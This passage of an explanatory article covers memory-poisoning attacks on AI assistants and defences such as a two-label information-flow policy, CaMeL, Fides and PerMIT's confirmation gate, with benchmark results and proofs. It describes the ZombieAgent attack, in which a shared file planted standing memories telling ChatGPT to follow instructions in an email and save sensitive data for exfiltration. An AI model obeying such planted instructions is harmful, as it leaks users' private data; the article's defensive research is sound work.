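| Two-label policy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Sending a reply after reading the inbox |

The attack succeeded at most 5% of the time in 23 of the 28 combinations. Four of the five exceptions involved the length limit, which made no difference to Gemini with the explicit list. The search found attacks short enough to fit within the limit. "Prefers Ostrel grinders" is only 23 characters long, so a length limit would not stop it.

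Some attacks worked even when the memory store held only user messages, and the reason is less clear, since the attacker's email should never have entered memory. The assistant may sometimes have found the malicious email in the inbox again, because a few attacks on Gemini also succeeded without any memory.

To measure the cost, the researchers tested seven kinds of legitimate task. They report the ordinary average of the seven success rates and also the harmonic mean:

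H = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇)

Here x₁ to x₇ are the success rates on the seven tasks. The harmonic mean is zero if any task always fails, even when the average is high. With Gemini and the searchable archive, both means were 99% without a defence. Under the two-label policy, the average fell to 71%, the score if five tasks always succeeded and two always failed, and the harmonic mean fell to zero. With the length limit, the average was 89% and the harmonic mean was 88%, but 30% of attacks got through.

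Storing only user messages made the assistant much worse at recalling its own suggestions. With the archive, the success rate on that task fell from 95% to 25% for Gemini and from 100% to zero for GPT-5-mini. If the assistant had drawn up a training plan for Ines over several weeks, it would probably be unable to recall it. But Gemini with Mem0 improved by 42 percentage points on two other tasks, which the researchers attribute to less clutter in the store.

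Banning memory writes once the inbox was open eliminated two tasks and left the others almost unchanged. The two were recalling something from that session and writing a reply using facts saved in it. The two-label policy also eliminated two tasks, including a simple reply whose content the user had dictated in full. A third task, which combines inbox content with older memories in a reply, seems to need the same forbidden combination of reading and sending, but the paper doesn't explain why the policy didn't eliminate it.

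The best choice therefore depends on what people use the assistant for. Das and colleagues had no public data on this, so they compared three hypothetical patterns of use. Banning writes worked best for users who mostly want the assistant to recall things, and storing only user messages for those who mostly use it for email.

### What the proof covers

Das and colleagues describe the two-label policy as provably secure. Their proof considers an attack in which a planted memory makes the assistant send an email in a later session. The assistant saved that memory after reading the inbox, so the memory is tainted. It must be in the context to cause the email, and retrieving it taints the session. The rules allow the assistant to send email only in a clean session, so the attack can't succeed.

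This argument holds for any model and any wording of the attack, but only if the designer has listed every tool that brings in outside text and every tool that can send data out. The simulated assistant had two ways to read email and three ways to send it. ChatGPT also leaked data through images and links, so its designers would have had to list those too. The list would also miss pasted text, because no tool reads it. Das and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent writes tainted content into a clean memory or leaks data covertly through the arguments of a permitted tool call.

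The guarantee also covers only sending. A tainted memory can still change an answer, as the Ostrel note would. An injected instruction could also delete Ines's memories, since a deletion sends nothing.

A program can also fail to follow the rules in the proof. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on other models. Under the supposedly provable policy, 2 of 20 attacks on GLM-5 succeeded with the explicit list, and 2 of 20 with Mem0. The researchers traced the problem to the email search tool. It marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the tool for sending email checked a different one, which still showed the session as trusted. The logs show that the software allowed emails the policy should have blocked, but not whether a planted memory caused them.

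### Why labels have to outlast the task

Two earlier systems, CaMeL and Fides, apply information-flow control while an agent carries out a task. They build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work and has access to tools, while a second model without tools reads untrusted text. The planner handles that text only by reference, without reading it.

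CaMeL isolates planning from untrusted content and attaches permissions, called capabilities, to the data. It checks these before passing a value to a tool, and may ask the user to confirm. Fides tracks labels on the results of tool calls. It can hide a result from the planning model, or have a separate model inspect the result and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

Either system could recognise the coffee article as untrusted while Ines's assistant was summarising it. But if the memory store keeps only the sentence about grinders, the label disappears when the task ends, and in May the preference looks like hers. The two-label policy prevents this by saving the label with the note and applying it again on retrieval.

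Some evidence suggests that the gap matters. According to Jiang and colleagues, Louck (2026) tested a capability-based design that treated retrieved memories as trusted, and attacks succeeded. They caution that the fault was in that configuration and that the result doesn't show every version of CaMeL or Fides would fail.

Strict separation can also make an agent useless for open-ended work. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed none of the changing tasks. This is presumably because an agent often has to read one result before deciding what to do next.

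### PerMIT's confirmation gate

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues developed mainly at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, is meant to preserve the agent's ability to change its plan. It treats everything the user types as trusted. Web pages, files, pasted text and the output of every tool go into an untrusted part of memory, which the main model can't read. A second model, which has no tools, searches that part and returns a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

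In the researchers' example, an agent searches the web for a user's dentist, and one result contains a planted instruction. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister. The main model receives a handle for the number and puts the handle in the body of the email. Before the email goes out, the software opens a confirmation gate, which shows the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's request. If the text is the planted instruction, the user rejects it and the software sends nothing. If it is the phone number, the user accepts it, and the software stores a trusted copy that the agent can read and reuse with the email tool.

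The first of PerMIT's two theorems, Action Integrity, concerns sensitive tools. It states that every value reaching such a tool is either something the user typed exactly or something she accepted, character for character, for that tool. The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole:

D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⟹ B(run 1) = B(run 2)

The two runs start from the same trusted state and have the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted content can differ in any way. D is the complete record of what the software displayed and what the person at the gate decided. B is the main model's behaviour, including its tool calls and replies. By the theorem, if D is the same in both runs, so is B. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing something that appears in the display record.

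This goes further than the two-label policy because it also covers answers. In May, the Ostrel note would sit behind a handle, and the model couldn't use it to recommend a grinder unless someone had accepted it. But grinder reviews would sit behind handles too, so the model would need approval to read the material a good recommendation depends on.

Both theorems assume that the software labels content correctly by source, never alters a stored entry, and displays text faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends it for that tool. The approval doesn't cover how the agent uses the value later. If Ines approves an email address as the text of a message, the agent could reuse it as the recipient of another message without asking. The two instructions that exposed her passport in the Trips folder could also pass one at a time, since PerMIT doesn't review approved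 values together.

The researchers checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This makes an error in the logic unlikely, but Lean checked only a model of PerMIT. A working product may not match that model, as the coding error in the two-label policy shows.

### Who decides at the gate

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with seven models on attacks from Trojan Hippo Bench. They put the malicious text straight into untrusted memory, ran the agent, and then separately tried to pass the attacker's address to the email tool. Language models made the decisions at the gate, with the agent's own model checking each value in one arrangement and a small Qwen model doing so in two others. No attack succeeded in any of the three.

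That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. On four of the models, the researchers also tested a gate that accepted everything, and the attacks succeeded in only 10% of cases on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 and in none on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sonnet had resisted every attack without a defence, so its zero with PerMIT is little evidence that the defence works. The researchers also didn't optimise the attacks against the models at the gate, and they call this an open question.

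PerMIT preserved far more of the assistant's usefulness than the two-label policy did. When the agent's own model checked the values, the harmonic mean across the seven kinds of task was between 79% and 90% on the four main models. It was zero on all four under the two-label policy. But GPT-5.4 reached 79% with PerMIT, compared with 99% with an ordinary searchable archive and no defence.

Part of the loss came from mistakes at the gate. The agents' own models rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values, and the small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. With one of the Qwen models at the gate, Kimi's harmonic mean fell to 50%, compared with 90% when every gate decision was correct.

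A person might decide better but would have many decisions to make. In 120 harmless checks, the software opened the gate between 98 and 125 times, roughly once per check, so approval fatigue could set in here too. PerMIT's theorems would still hold if Ines clicked "accept" every time, because they assume each click is a considered decision.

The researchers propose to reduce this burden by sharing approvals. Once 10 people or agents have accepted the same entry for the same tool, others can use it without a check. If someone objects, up to 31 later reviewers vote, and 20 acceptances clear the entry. Suppose each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry 60% of the time, and the attacker controls two accounts, one of which can vote on disputes. The chance of the entry getting through is then at most:

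0.4⁸ + P(at least 19 of 30 honest reviewers accept) ≈ 0.07% + 0.83% ≈ 0.9%

The first term covers an entry that nobody disputes, and the second covers one that survives a dispute. Requiring more than 10 approvals reduces only the first term, so the total can't fall below 0.83% unless the reviewers improve. The upper limit applies to each attempt. If attempts were independent and each had this maximum chance, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

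Five billion simulated attempts stayed within the limit, but the researchers chose the reviewers' accuracy themselves. The simulations also show that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, which could happen if most people left the decision to the same model. In a live test with communities of agents, none of the 12 planted entries became trusted. Like Sharma's voting, this kind of sharing suits common knowledge better than personal preferences.

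### ZombieAgent and a rule that worked in one direction

ChatGPT already had some separation between memory and tools when Radware attacked it in 2025. It barred memory from chats that had used connected apps, and it wouldn't open web addresses that an attacker had supplied through memory.

The ZombieAgent attack got around both restrictions. It began with a file that the user shared directly with ChatGPT, so no connected app was involved and ChatGPT could still save memories. The file planted two standing instructions. The first was to read an email with a certain subject and follow the instructions in it before answering each message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

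In a later chat, ChatGPT read its memory before it opened Gmail, and the rule on connected apps didn't forbid that sequence. The memory only had to direct ChatGPT to the email, which contained the web addresses for sending out the data, so the restriction on addresses in memory didn't apply either.

Under the two-label policy, a memory from the shared file would be tainted, and reading it would taint the new chat before ChatGPT reached Gmail. The software would then refuse to open the attacker's web addresses. This assumes the designer had counted shared files as a source of untrusted text and opening a web address as a way to send data. The policy would not have helped with another of Radware's demonstrations, in which altered memories of a user's medical history led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

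OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost three months after the first report, but Radware doesn't describe the change. The rule on connected apps may have changed since then, because ChatGPT can now draw memories from some of those apps.

### Modes without memory

The simplest separation is to do without memory for some kinds of work. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories while the feature is off, so no new poisoned memories can be saved and existing ones have no effect. OpenAI also offers project-only memory, under which chats in a project can't draw on conversations outside it. If Ines discussed her finances only in such a project, a note saved from the coffee article outside it couldn't affect those chats.

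Developers who connect their own tools to ChatGPT may have to work without memory. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT can't create new memories*, users found that memory stopped working when they turned on developer mode and returned when they turned it off. One complained that it was now harder to give detailed instructions for custom tools, which is a drawback of separating memory from tools. The thread contains no statement from OpenAI that security was the reason for the restriction.

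OpenAI set a clearer limit for its Atlas browser, which had an agent mode that could click through websites. Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes a help page from the launch saying that the agent could not "read or write ChatGPT memories". A malicious page therefore shouldn't have been able to plant a memory through the agent or get it to reveal existing ones. A memory planted earlier couldn't have influenced what the agent bought either. But the agent also wouldn't have known that a user was vegetarian when it ordered their groceries, unless they mentioned it again.

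But Atlas had a second store, called browser memories. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, users could turn these on, and the company produced them by summarising the pages users visited. One example records that the user regularly shops for speciality tea on two websites. OpenAI filtered the summaries for sensitive data such as bank account numbers and medical records, but describes no check for false claims planted by a page.

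OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explained in 2026 that the agent could use this store. Text from a website might therefore have influenced the agent in a later session, even though ChatGPT's main memory was off limits. The page lists several restrictions on the agent, such as a ban on downloading files, but doesn't mention ChatGPT memories. It may not be the page that Willison quoted, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI had dropped the limit.

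The limit no longer applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the separate agent mode in ChatGPT is no longer available and directs people to ChatGPT Work, which has a browser that runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user leaves.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, one task can combine websites with connected apps, for example to track a package using details from the user's email. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, and it is designed to ask before it makes a booking or a payment. The help page doesn't state whether ChatGPT can read or write memories during such a task, so users can't tell from it whether a website ChatGPT visits while they're away could cause it to save a memory.
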